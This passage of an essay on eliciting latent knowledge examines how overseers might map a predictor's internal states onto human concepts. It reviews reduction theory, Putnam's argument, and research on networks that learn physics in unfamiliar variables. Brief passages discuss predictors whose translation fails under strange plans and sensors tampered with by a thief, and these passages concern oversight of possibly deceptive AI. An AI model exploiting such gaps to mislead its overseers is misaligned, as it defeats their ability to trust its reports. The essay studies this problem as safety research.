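The two descriptions of the orbit agree exactly because they express the same theory. Different theories usually agree only approximately, and only in some situations. Philosophers of science study such cases as intertheoretic reduction, in which one theory accounts for the success of another within a limited range. In the classic version, due to Ernest Nagel, "bridge laws" connect the terms of the two theories. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) replaces them with a bridge map, a smooth function from the states of the lower-level theory to the states of the higher-level one, together with a constraint on how those states evolve. This is a translation map that has to satisfy the dynamics condition approximately:

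|T(F(s)) − G(T(s))| ≤ δ, for every state s in a domain D and every length of time up to t.

Kinetic energy shows why the domain matters. Newton's formula is ½mv², while special relativity gives (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At low speeds, Newton's value is too low by a fraction of about ¾v²/c². The error is less than one part in 100 million for the Earth's motion around the Sun and 0.75% at a tenth of light speed. At eight tenths of light speed, Newton's formula gives 0.32mc² instead of 0.667mc², which is about 52% too low.

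Whether a translation is correct also depends on how long it has to stay accurate. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and general relativity accounts for 43 arcseconds of this turning per century that Newton's theory does not explain. A Newtonian translation of the orbit is very accurate for next year, but after 1.5 million years at that rate, the orbit's long axis would point the opposite way from the Newtonian forecast.

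*The Geometry of Reduction* (2018) describes a useful consistency check. A physicist can get from relativistic quantum mechanics to Newtonian mechanics by leaving out relativity first and quantum effects second, or the other way round. Where the Newtonian model works, both routes give approximately the same position and momentum for a charged particle. Overseers could similarly try translating an AI's state through two different intermediate descriptions and comparing the answers, although agreement would mean little if both translations shared a mistake.

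A translation of "the diamond is in the vault" should also come with a domain, an error margin and a time limit. The domain is the hardest of these to specify, because an AI that searches through strange plans may find one that puts the predictor into states where the translation no longer holds.

### Could a proof of reduction supply the map?

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Can ELK Be Brute-Forced? Intertheoretic Reduction*, suggested using reduction to solve ELK. It assumes unlimited computing power and a predictor that only makes predictions and does not try to mislead anyone. It also assumes that something strongly correlated with the real diamond matters to the predictor's forecasts. The proposal has two steps:

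1. Formalise the human model of physics, assuming it is true enough or that people can check whether it is.
2. Prove that the predictor's model reduces to the human model under normal conditions. The proof would provide the correspondence between the two ontologies.

This approach is attractive because overseers would derive the map instead of training a reporter and hoping that it is honest. The post cites the reduction of general relativity to Newtonian mechanics as a precedent. It mainly argues that there should be one canonical way to match two models of physics, because if several matches were equally good, human physics would not be "grounded in anything at all".

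That argument is too strong if "match" means agreement between laws. The map that runs half an orbit ahead fits Newton's laws as well as the correct one does, yet Newtonian physics is still grounded. The laws don't determine sizes either. Doubling every distance and multiplying GM by eight leaves the timing of every orbit unchanged, which is why astronomers knew the relative sizes of the planets' orbits long before they could state any of them in miles. Observations determine both the position along the orbit and the scale. A proof of reduction would therefore have to cover the sensors, which a clever thief would attack, as well as the laws.

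The post lists three problems. The predictor might mix high-level and low-level variables haphazardly, use several models of physics at once, or rely on heuristics instead of laws. Using several models looks the most manageable problem, because a translator could use a separate map for each domain and require the maps to agree where the domains overlap. Heuristics are harder, because a predictor might forecast a diamond on camera only because the camera showed one a moment ago, and that rule contains no physics to reduce. The post replies that such a predictor does not, in ARC's sense, know the consequences of the laws beyond its heuristics. That is fair, but it means the method could fail on a predictor that knows about a theft through a rule of thumb instead of a physical law.

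Even a complete proof would not define "diamond" or "vault", and it would show only that two models agree. *ELK Thought Dump* observes that if the beliefs of two agents, Alice and Bob, correspond, then they believe the same things, but both can be mistaken. If a predictor wrongly takes GM to be 2, a correct translation reports the resulting force of 8 at the closest point.

### Cheap truth

Overseers of a real system would probably begin with a list of questions that people have already answered, which is much weaker than a proof. Many wrong maps can fit such a list. Suppose a predictor has only eight possible internal states, and people have correctly answered a yes-or-no question for four of them. A map that agrees with those answers can still give either answer for each of the other four states, so 2⁴ = 16 maps fit, and at most one of them is the intended translation. Each further answer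 halves the number of maps that fit, but a network with just 100 on-off units has 2¹⁰⁰ states, and people can answer the question for only a tiny fraction of them.

More elaborate questions do not remove the difficulty. For a given set of human answers, there may be a way of assigning words to things that makes every answer true even though "diamond" refers to the predictor's representation of eggs, with the meanings of "vault", "stolen" and every other word adjusted to compensate. Truth in this sense is easy to achieve, because a reporter can change what the words refer to.

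The philosopher Hilary Putnam built his model-theoretic argument on this fact in 1980. Suppose a theory passes every test anyone could devise, and some assignment of its words to objects makes it true. If someone shuffles the objects and adjusts every word to match, the same sentences remain true, although "cat" may now refer to cherries. Putnam concluded that the truth of the sentences cannot settle what the words refer to. Critics answered that causal connections settle it, since people use the word "cat" because of cats. Putnam replied that this adds one more sentence to the theory, and that the word "cause" is as open to reinterpretation as the rest.

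The mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that physics reveals only the structure of the world. If we know only that some relation with a certain structure holds among a set of things, we know almost nothing about them except how many there are. For example, any eight states can be arranged in a single loop in 5,040 ways, so the claim that some relation links a predictor's eight states in a loop is true whatever the predictor is like. The claim becomes informative only if we specify the relation, for instance by saying that each state leads to the next when the network runs.

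### How far can overseers narrow the choice?

Overseers of a neural network have an advantage over the people in Putnam's argument, because they can run the network and change its state instead of just adding sentences about it. Suppose the eight states concern a lamp that switches on or off every second. In states 1 to 4 the camera can see the lamp, and in states 5 to 8 something covers the camera. The predictor cycles in order through states 1 to 4 or through states 5 to 8. People have labelled the first four states on, off, on, off.

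| What T has to satisfy | Maps that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 |
| The four human labels | 16 |
| Also, the lamp changes every second | 2 |
| Also, covering the camera does not affect the lamp | 1 |

The dynamics condition removes 14 of the 16 maps, because the answers for states 5 to 8 now have to alternate too. It doesn't determine whether they begin with on or off, since neither loop leads to the other. That can be determined by an intervention. If covering the camera takes the predictor from state 1 to state 5, the lamp must be on in both. But this works only if the overseer knows what the intervention did. If it had also switched the lamp, the other map would be correct. This is a milder form of Putnam's difficulty, because someone has to interpret the intervention.

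Simplicity could also choose between the last two maps. "The lamp is on in odd-numbered states" is a short rule that fits the labels and gives the right answer for all eight states. But if someone had swapped the numbers of states 5 and 6, and of 7 and 8, the same rule would give the wrong answer in every covered state. In a real network the numbering is less arbitrary, because researchers can measure simplicity in terms of the network's own activations. Even then, the simplest map might not be the intended one, and ARC's comparison of the direct translator with the human simulator gives a reason to doubt that it is.

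The lamp example also makes interventions look more decisive than they are in large networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that performs a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task, even under interventions. The main assumptions are that the network's state still identifies its input at every layer and that, for any given output, each layer has some state that produces it. The map itself can then recover the input, compute whatever the algorithm requires and choose a state that leads to the desired output.

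They also found such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences that introduce two people and have one give something to the other, where the correct next word is the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. To test a map, the researchers copied the part of the network's state that supposedly held this variable from a run on one sentence into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. With a flexible nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

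In the same experiments, linear maps matched the algorithm well only when the language model had learned the task. Allowing only linear maps would therefore help, but it would also reject a correct translation, because the true map from orbit shape to force is nonlinear. If researchers drop the linear restriction, they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

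*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that linear maps can mislead too. In its thought experiment, a neuron is added to a language model. The neuron registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman and has no effect on anything else. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into a single feature at 45° to both. Suppose the neuron's value is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the verb direction's value is −1 for singular. Copying the combined feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds 3 to both values. The verb value rises to 2, and "is" becomes "are". This result wrongly suggests that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. The paper reports features of this kind in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical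 agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful interpretation but not sufficient.

A similar problem arose earlier in philosophy, when Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of their argument. The paper accepts that these contrived matches count as implementing an algorithm in a minimal sense, but argues that a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. For example, a child who uses a general notion of sameness to tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation should also succeed when arrows replace the pictures.

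This test catches some of the contrived maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low. For the orbit, a translator could fit T on ellipses with an eccentricity of 0.5 and test it on one with a = 1 and e = 0.9. The correct formula puts the closest point at a distance of 0.1, where the force is 100, but a table memorised from the first orbits has no entry for that point.

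## Do networks learn correct physics in unfamiliar terms?

Networks sometimes represent correct physics in unfamiliar terms, but so far the differences have mostly been shallow. Usually the network uses unfamiliar variables or stores familiar ones in an unfamiliar way, and researchers who already knew the physics could often convert them to familiar ones, at least roughly. None of the experiments below produced a correct law of motion that physicists did not already have. The designers' decisions about architecture and data also explain much of what seems to originate in the network, and they can make its physics look more familiar or more foreign than it is.

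### Sun-centred angles from Earth-based data

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020; first posted in 2018) introduced a network called SciNet. Its encoder compresses observations into a few numbers, called the bottleneck. Its decoder receives those numbers and a question, such as where a particle will be at time t, and outputs an answer. The decoder never receives the original observations, so any information about them must pass through the bottleneck. Because the decoder is given the question, the bottleneck only has to store what the questions require, not everything the network observed.

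For a damped pendulum, SciNet stored the frequency and the damping in separate neurons and set the spare ones to zero. The designers had encouraged this separation by training the network to make the stored numbers statistically independent.

In the best-known result, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. The designers let its two stored numbers change only by adding a constant each week. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards against the stars, so its angle from Earth can't follow this rule. But on circular orbits, the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun grow steadily, by about 6.9° and 3.7° a week. After training on 3,665 simulated weekly observations, the two stored numbers were linear combinations of these Sun-centred angles.

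The restriction to adding a constant, together with the circular orbits that the designers simulated, comes close to dictating this answer. One of the two angles was practically in the data already, because the Sun as seen from Earth is exactly opposite Earth as seen from the Sun. Write θ_S and θ_M for the angles of the Sun and Mars from Earth. The encoder then had to compute only one new quantity, the angle of Mars around the Sun:

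φ_M = θ_M + arcsin(sin(θ_M − θ_S) / 1.52),

where 1.52 is the ratio of the two orbits' radii. The network's own contribution to the unfamiliar form was to mix the two Sun-centred angles. The sum of the angles grows by a constant each week, and so does their difference, so nothing in the training favoured keeping them apart. Anyone who suspects such a mixture can undo it by solving two linear equations. Iten and colleagues thought that their methods might lead to entirely new representations in more complex cases, and said that extracting human insight from those remained challenging.

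### Four variables that nobody could name

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave a network much less guidance. They trained it to predict the next frames of a video, then asked how many variables it needed. A single frame contains 49,152 numbers, but the state of a swinging pendulum has only two variables, its angle and angular velocity.

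The network compresses each pair of frames into a code of, say, 64 numbers, which is a point in a 64-dimensional space. If the system has d variables, these points lie on a d-dimensional surface, and the number of neighbours within a small distance r of any point grows as r^d. We can therefore estimate d from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with r. Doubling r gives 4 times as many neighbours if d is 2 and 16 times as many if d is 4. A second network then compresses the code into d numbers.

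A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from another, has four variables. The method's estimate was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), the researchers' own school. Chen and colleagues rounded every estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 5, so the correct count depended partly on human knowledge of mechanics. For systems with no known answer, the method gave 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire.

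The researchers then tried to identify the four variables the network had found for the double pendulum. Two loosely matched the angles of the arms. They compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but Columbia Engineering quotes Chen as saying that "nothing seemed to match perfectly". The network also produced different variables each time they restarted it, although the number of variables stayed the same.

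If four numbers describe the pendulum completely, so does any reversible scrambling of them. Training did not favor one scrambling over another, because it required only that the second network could rebuild the larger code from its four numbers. The unfamiliar form came from the network's random starting point, since the designers had not constrained it.

The model's four variables still encoded the familiar quantities, at least roughly. Given correct values for 30% of the data, a small network learned to compute each arm's angle and angular velocity from all four variables together. Its typical error was about 10° for each angle, and 88° and 127° per second for the two angular velocities. A translation map can therefore exist even if no single variable in the model matches a human one. But the researchers needed labelled examples to find the map, and had to know in advance to look for angular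 velocity. A follow-up, *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), still called the choice of state variables a fundamental challenge.

### How a transformer computes an oscillation

A network might also calculate with familiar variables in an unfamiliar way. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) asked whether transformers use known methods or "alien physics".

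The researchers began with a simpler task, in which the transformer had to infer a hidden number w from examples of y = wx and apply it to a new x. There is more than one correct way to do this. Given one example (x₁, y₁) and a new x₂, a network can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply it by x₂, or it can compute x₂/x₁ and multiply that by y₁, without ever computing w. Some of their 25 small models seemed to store w². When the researchers edited these models' activations to make w equal 0.5, the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the models store w², because squaring removes the sign. This is a small but clear example of a network developing an unfamiliar encoding on its own.

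The main experiment used a mass on a spring. The transformers received its position x and velocity v at a series of moments and predicted the next pair. Kantamneni and colleagues compared three standard numerical methods. A linear multistep method combines several past states and their rates of change. A Taylor expansion adds successive corrections to the latest state. The matrix exponential multiplies the latest state by a single matrix, which is exact for a time step Δt of any length. Without friction it amounts to:

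- next x = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)
- next v = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

where ω sets how fast the mass oscillates. Each method needs its own intermediate quantity, so the researchers looked for those quantities in the activations. The first three rows of this table are on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Test (no friction) | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
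| Best recovery of the quantity by a linear probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between recovery and the model's accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation in activations that the quantity explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of models that still beat guessing when only this quantity remains | 44% | 44% | 72% |

For the last row, the researchers replaced a model's activations with ones rebuilt from the quantity alone. They concluded that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, and that the scores of the other two methods may be by-products of it. The matrix exponential method is familiar physics, since the two formulas above are the textbook solution for a spring, applied one step at a time.

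The designers chose the three candidates, however, so the experiment could not have identified a method nobody had thought of. Such a method would have shown up only as low scores for all three. The scores were low for systems with friction, where the matrix exponential's quantity explained at most 16% of the variation in activations. That could mean the models use an unfamiliar method, or only that the tests work badly on a harder problem.

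### Do two networks learn the same theory?

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that can learn either Hamiltonian or Lagrangian mechanics, or something else. Earlier networks had the rules of one theory built in. The new one, called MASS, has to learn the rule as well. It receives a body's position x and velocity y and predicts its acceleration in three steps:

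1. A small network, separate for each physical system, computes a single number S from x and y.
2. A fixed layer computes derivatives of S. Write S_x for the rate at which S changes with x, S_yy for its second derivative in y, and so on. The layer starts with x, y, S_x and S_y, and multiplies them by up to two of the second derivatives or their inverses. This gives 4 + 24 + 144 = 172 terms.
3. A final layer, which all the systems share, adds up the terms using learned weights.

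The function S and the final weights together make up the network's theory. For a spring with mass and stiffness 1, the correct acceleration is −x, and both textbook theories give it:

- Hamiltonian: S = ½y² + ½x² and acceleration = −S_x = −x.
- Lagrangian: S = ½y² − ½x² and acceleration = (S_x − S_xy·y)/S_yy = −x.

The two versions of S differ in one sign. The Hamiltonian adds kinetic and potential energy, while the Lagrangian subtracts the potential energy.

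When Fu and colleagues trained one network on the spring, its predictions were accurate but its theory was messy. The single term x would have been enough, yet the network gave significant weight to about 42 terms, such as S_xx·x. Most of the mess arose because the designers had given the network a list of terms in which the same quantity appears many times. For example, if S is quadratic, as in both textbook versions, S_xx is a constant and S_xx·x is a multiple of x. The significant terms fell into three groups: multiples of x, of y and of S_x.

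The theories became simpler as the researchers added more systems, first a pendulum, then a body moving under gravity, then a spring at speeds close to that of light. In one network, the number of significant terms for the original spring fell from 20 to 6. This happened because the systems share a final layer. A rule that worked for the spring by coincidence fails for a pendulum, where S_xx usually varies with the angle, so S_xx·x and x are no longer interchangeable. The order of training also affected which terms the networks used. Networks that began with the spring kept relying on x, while those that began with harder systems relied more on S_x and y.

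#### Comparing theories across seeds

Fu and colleagues tested whether different networks agree by training 50 on the same system, each with different random starting weights. They recorded how much each of the 172 terms contributed to the prediction in 512 states, then reduced each network's record to its main direction of variation. These directions were strongly correlated between most pairs of networks, and the researchers concluded that the networks had learned the same underlying theory.

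That conclusion is too strong. According to the paper's appendix, the main direction in the four simpler systems corresponds mostly to the true acceleration. Two accurate networks have to predict the same acceleration, whatever theory each has learned.

A better test is to examine S itself. The researchers fitted each network's S with a weighted sum of kinetic and potential energy, and called the theory Hamiltonian if the weights had the same sign and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. Over 90% of networks trained on only the spring or the pendulum came out as Hamiltonian. As gravity, the fast spring and two invented systems were added to the training, a growing share came out as Lagrangian. The label can be fragile, though, because many of the learned functions lay close to the border between the two theories, where one weight is near zero and a small change would flip its sign.

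The paper suggests that the Lagrangian is the only accurate theory that the 172 terms allow. But the choice of coordinates had already put the Hamiltonian at a disadvantage, because MASS receives velocities and has to output accelerations. For the fast spring, with the speed of light set to 1, the true acceleration is −x(1 − y²)^(3/2), which is −0.216x at y = 0.8. The Hamiltonian rule, with S equal to the energy, gives −x, which is 4.6 times the true value. However, −x is the correct rate of change of the body's momentum. The error doesn't show at low speeds with a mass of 1, because momentum and velocity are then the same number. If MASS had worked with momentum instead of velocity, the Hamiltonian theory would have been exact. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes on future work, and say that it makes the switch less surprising.

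Agreement among the networks also grew partly because some dropped out. Across 1,000 seeds, the share of networks that had been accurate at every stage fell with each new system, although some that failed on an easy system recovered when a harder one was added.

The most useful result for translation is a conversion of the network's terms into those of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian rules. The Lagrangian rule has two terms, S_x/S_yy and S_xy·y/S_yy. The researchers split each network term's contribution between these two, with shares that had to add up to 1, and measured how well the totals matched. They did the same for the Hamiltonian's single term. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

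| System | Match to Lagrangian | Match to Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Fast spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Second invented system | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

When the researchers instead used two arbitrary terms as the target, the conversion typically failed. So a long, unfamiliar sum can be a known theory in another form, and a simple linear map can reveal this. The two theories are hard to tell apart on the fast spring but clearly distinguishable on the double pendulum. As with the oscillator, the researchers could run this test only because they already had both candidate theories.

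### Inside large physics models

MASS is tiny, and whether large networks converge on similar representations is a separate question. Since late 2025, researchers have been examining larger networks trained on weather records, simulations and particle collisions. Many of these researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

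MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied the method to GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. One of 4,096 features tracked tropical cyclones. A detector based on that feature scored 0.48 on a scale that penalises both missed cyclones and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The best detector based on a single neuron scored 0.01. GraphCast's representation of a cyclone is therefore fairly recognisable in the features but not in single neurons. Strengthening the feature made the forecast storms stronger, and weakening it made them weaker. Other features tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. The evidence for those features is only correlational.

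Some features followed the grid on which GraphCast computes and had nothing to do with weather. These unfamiliar features came directly from the architecture its designers chose. As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the analysis on a GraphCast with random weights, whose features mainly picked out fixed regions of the globe.

Video models provide another example of an unfamiliar encoding. A person can describe the direction of a moving object with one angle. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that earlier work by Joseph and colleagues found that the model VideoMAE spreads this direction over 40 to 80 dimensions.

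In two other studies, the designers had built familiar physics into the training. *PhysSAE* (2026) examined physics-informed networks for 12 equations and found that successful ones encode the terms of the equation they solve, while failed ones rely on coordinates instead. These networks train on the equation itself, so one would expect to find its terms. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that generates collisions like those at the Large Hadron Collider. The Z boson is a short-lived particle that can decay into two muons, whose energies and directions reveal its mass, about 91 GeV. The model was not given information about which muons came from a Z. By adding a vector to the model's activations, the researchers could move the mass anywhere from about 80 to 105 GeV while leaving most other muon pairs alone. But the designers had also trained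 the model to reproduce the combined masses of groups of particles, so it did not learn that mass was a useful quantity entirely by itself.

Walrus, the large model of fluids and similar systems, is the hardest case to interpret because two studies of it suggest different answers. *Physics Steering* averaged its activations over simulations with vortices and subtracted the average over smooth flows. Adding this difference to the activations during new forecasts created vortices in smooth flows, and subtracting it removed them. The same difference worked in simulations of colliding gases, and in a simulated chemical reaction, where fluid vortices do not exist, it turned moving spots into spirals. That suggests a general representation of rotation. However, the researchers chose the contrast between vortices and smooth flow, so they were bound to find a representation of a human concept if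 one was there. They also leave open whether the altered flows obey physics. When creating a vortex took a strong intervention, the pressure and velocity fields became badly distorted.

*Sparse probes and murky physics* started from the network's own features instead. It extracted 22,528 of them from a middle layer and compared them with enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid swirls. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time, but well over a thousand others were also statistically significant, so correlation could not identify which features matter. Some features responded to the same structures in two simulations early on, but stopped matching as the flows developed. The study found no stable correspondence between features and familiar quantities.

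The two results are compatible, because Walrus can contain a usable direction for vortices and still do most of its computing in other terms, and the studies looked at different layers. But the second study could not rule out that its own tools had produced the disorder. It is also uncertain whether the unfamiliar features encode correct physics. Walrus's one-step forecasts look right by eye, but they systematically contain too much fine structure and too little structure at intermediate scales.

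## What happened when researchers looked for Newton's laws in orbit predictors?

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, and his laws let astronomers forecast the planets' positions accurately. Decades later Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also covers cannon balls, tides and satellite launches (MIT, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, 2025). *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to forecast orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's mechanics, and concluded that its network had not. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) then trained similar networks and found that some of them had learned Kepler's description instead.

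Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins and represented each position as two tokens, one for x and one for y. With 1,000 positions per system, this gave 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from all the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² > 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

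### The inductive bias probe

A few data points fit many different rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those rules over others. A physicist who saw a handful of measurements of some unknown property of planets would first try rules that involve mass, distance and speed. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that has learned Newton's mechanics should show the same preference. Their test, the inductive bias probe, works as follows for orbits:

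1. Write down the state that the theory uses. For one planet and its star, Newton's state is six numbers: two for relative position, two for relative velocity, and the two masses.
2. Make 100 small datasets. Each contains 100 moments from different orbits, and the label for each moment is a weighted sum of the six numbers, with weights that come from a random draw.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset D, which means training it further on the new task. Write m̂_D(x) for that copy's answer to a new input x.
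4. Take pairs of new inputs and measure how similar the answers to them are, averaged over the 100 copies: Î(x_i, x_j) = −E_D[(m̂_D(x_i) − m̂_D(x_j))²]
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state instead of a list of positions. Call its result I*(x_i, x_j).
6. Sort the pairs by the oracle's result and average the network's result within each range from s to s′: IB(s, s′) = E[Î(x_i, x_j) | s ≤ I*(x_i, x_j) ≤ s′]

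If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, a plot of IB against I* follows a 45° line. (The general definition also allows other measures of error, and a simple function that converts one answer into the other before the comparison.)

If two inputs come from different solar systems but have the same six numbers, the oracle must give both the same answer whatever the labels were, so I* = 0. If three copies of the network answer 2, 5 and −1 for one input and 0, 6 and 1 for the other, the squared differences are 4, 1 and 4, which average 3, so Î = −3. The network is then treating two situations differently even though they are identical in Newton's theory.

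The probe checks only whether the network groups situations as the theory does. It doesn't score the answers as right or wrong, because 100 examples can fit more than one reasonable rule. The orbit network did badly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues present the probe's indifference to how a network encodes the state as an advantage, since the probe depends only on which states are equal. That is true of the version they used for board games, where every state gets a random label of 0 or 1. The orbit version is less neutral because its labels are weighted sums of Newton's variables. A network that stored the shape of the ellipse and the planet's place on it would have to learn the nonlinear conversion to those variables from 100 examples, which could move its results away from the 45° line. The need for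 this conversion is a less convincing explanation for the different answers to very similar states, since a smooth change of variables should mostly keep neighbouring states close together.

### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also tested for force directly. They fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. Its predictions at the other positions matched Newton's law poorly. An oracle that used the two most similar labelled states did well, so the labels were enough for a learner that had the right variables.

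The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force, using about 10,000 simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression on its predictions, with the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r as variables. They repeated the regression on five random samples, which they call galaxies. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

| Sample | Formula that the search returned for F, up to a constant factor |
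|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Only two of these formulas contain the distance. The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 always give a value between 0.54 and 1, while the true force falls by a factor of 100 when the distance grows tenfold.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. I think this conclusion relies too heavily on the formulas.

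According to the paper's appendix, one fine-tuned network produced all the answers, and the five samples are random draws from the same test set. If no short formula fits those answers, the search returns whichever poor fit scores best on each draw. The search recovered the correct law from the oracle's answers all five times, so it can find a law when there is one. The network's force predictions therefore follow no short law, but this does not show how the network forecasts orbits.

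Missing information doesn't seem to explain the failure. The network receives only positions, and a planet's mass barely affects its path when the star is far heavier. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled moments from every test system in the training data. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals their masses. The results were nearly the same, and this time the search returned F ∝ m₁/e^r.

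Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly did poorly on a smaller version of the test. Each received 450 positions of a planet, along with the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the size at the other 440. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. All three could have stated Newton's law of gravitation if asked, so a model can fail this kind of test even when it has learned the law in another form.

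### Ellipses instead of forces

Liu and colleagues started with the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. Before training, such a network has a random list of 768 numbers for each bin, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than bins on opposite sides of the solar system. Training has to arrange these lists into a map of space. A linear probe for the coordinates reached an R² of only about 0.86. For bins spread evenly from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), that means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun.

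In small experiments on sine waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins helped much more than giving each bin a longer list of numbers.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a network that cannot compute distances cannot compute gravity. But the network's forecasts are far more precise than 11 AU. Each bin has its own list of numbers, which preserves the position, and later layers could compute distances from it nonlinearly. The poor map better explains why the network failed the force test, in which it had to learn a simple function of position from a few labels.

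A follow-up paper, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), supports this. Christou, Kar and colleagues trained a nearly identical transformer on 100,000 orbits and fine-tuned it with 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force by the cosine of its angle from the true direction, where 1 is perfect. The plain network averaged 0.337, equivalent to a constant error of about 70°. The true force points from the planet to the star, and the input contains both positions, so finding its direction requires neither the masses nor the law of gravitation. The best of nine variants reached 0.544. It used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own activations change as the planet moves.

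#### Two steps or a hundred

To avoid the map problem, Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. At first this made long forecasts worse, because small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to correct such errors, and they forecast better than the networks that used bins.

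The researchers also varied the context, which is the number of past positions that the network can use. Newton's mechanics needs very few. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × force per unit mass.

Fitting an ellipse works better with a long stretch of the orbit. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity. For the ellipse, they probed for half its longest diameter, half its shortest diameter, and an arrow that points towards the planet's closest approach and is longer for more elongated orbits.

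| | Context of 100 positions | Context of 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the shape of the orbit | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the force | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| Long forecasts | More accurate | Less accurate |

At context lengths in between, the networks gradually became more Keplerian as the context grew.

Liu and colleagues attribute the better forecasts to Kepler's geometry, which they consider more robust to noise. Some of the advantage may come from having more data. If two positions 0.2 time units apart are each off by 0.1, which was the best noise level in training, the velocity computed from them is off by about 0.7. A planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at a speed of only 1 in these units. A network with 100 positions can average out much of this error, whatever theory it uses.

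The Newtonian result also depends on every simulated star having the same mass, with GM = 1. Two positions give a velocity, but measuring the acceleration, and from it the star's mass, takes a third. The network with a context of 2 can compute the force only because the star's mass never changes, so it has learned how gravity depends on distance but not how it depends on mass. A context of 2 would not be enough for the data of Vafa and colleagues, in which the heaviest stars have ten times the mass of the lightest.

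#### Which theory did the original network learn?

*Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu's post about the work, argues that the transformer of Vafa and colleagues learned Kepler's laws and that "world models are not unique". A network can forecast planets' positions by continuing an ellipse, just as people can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations.

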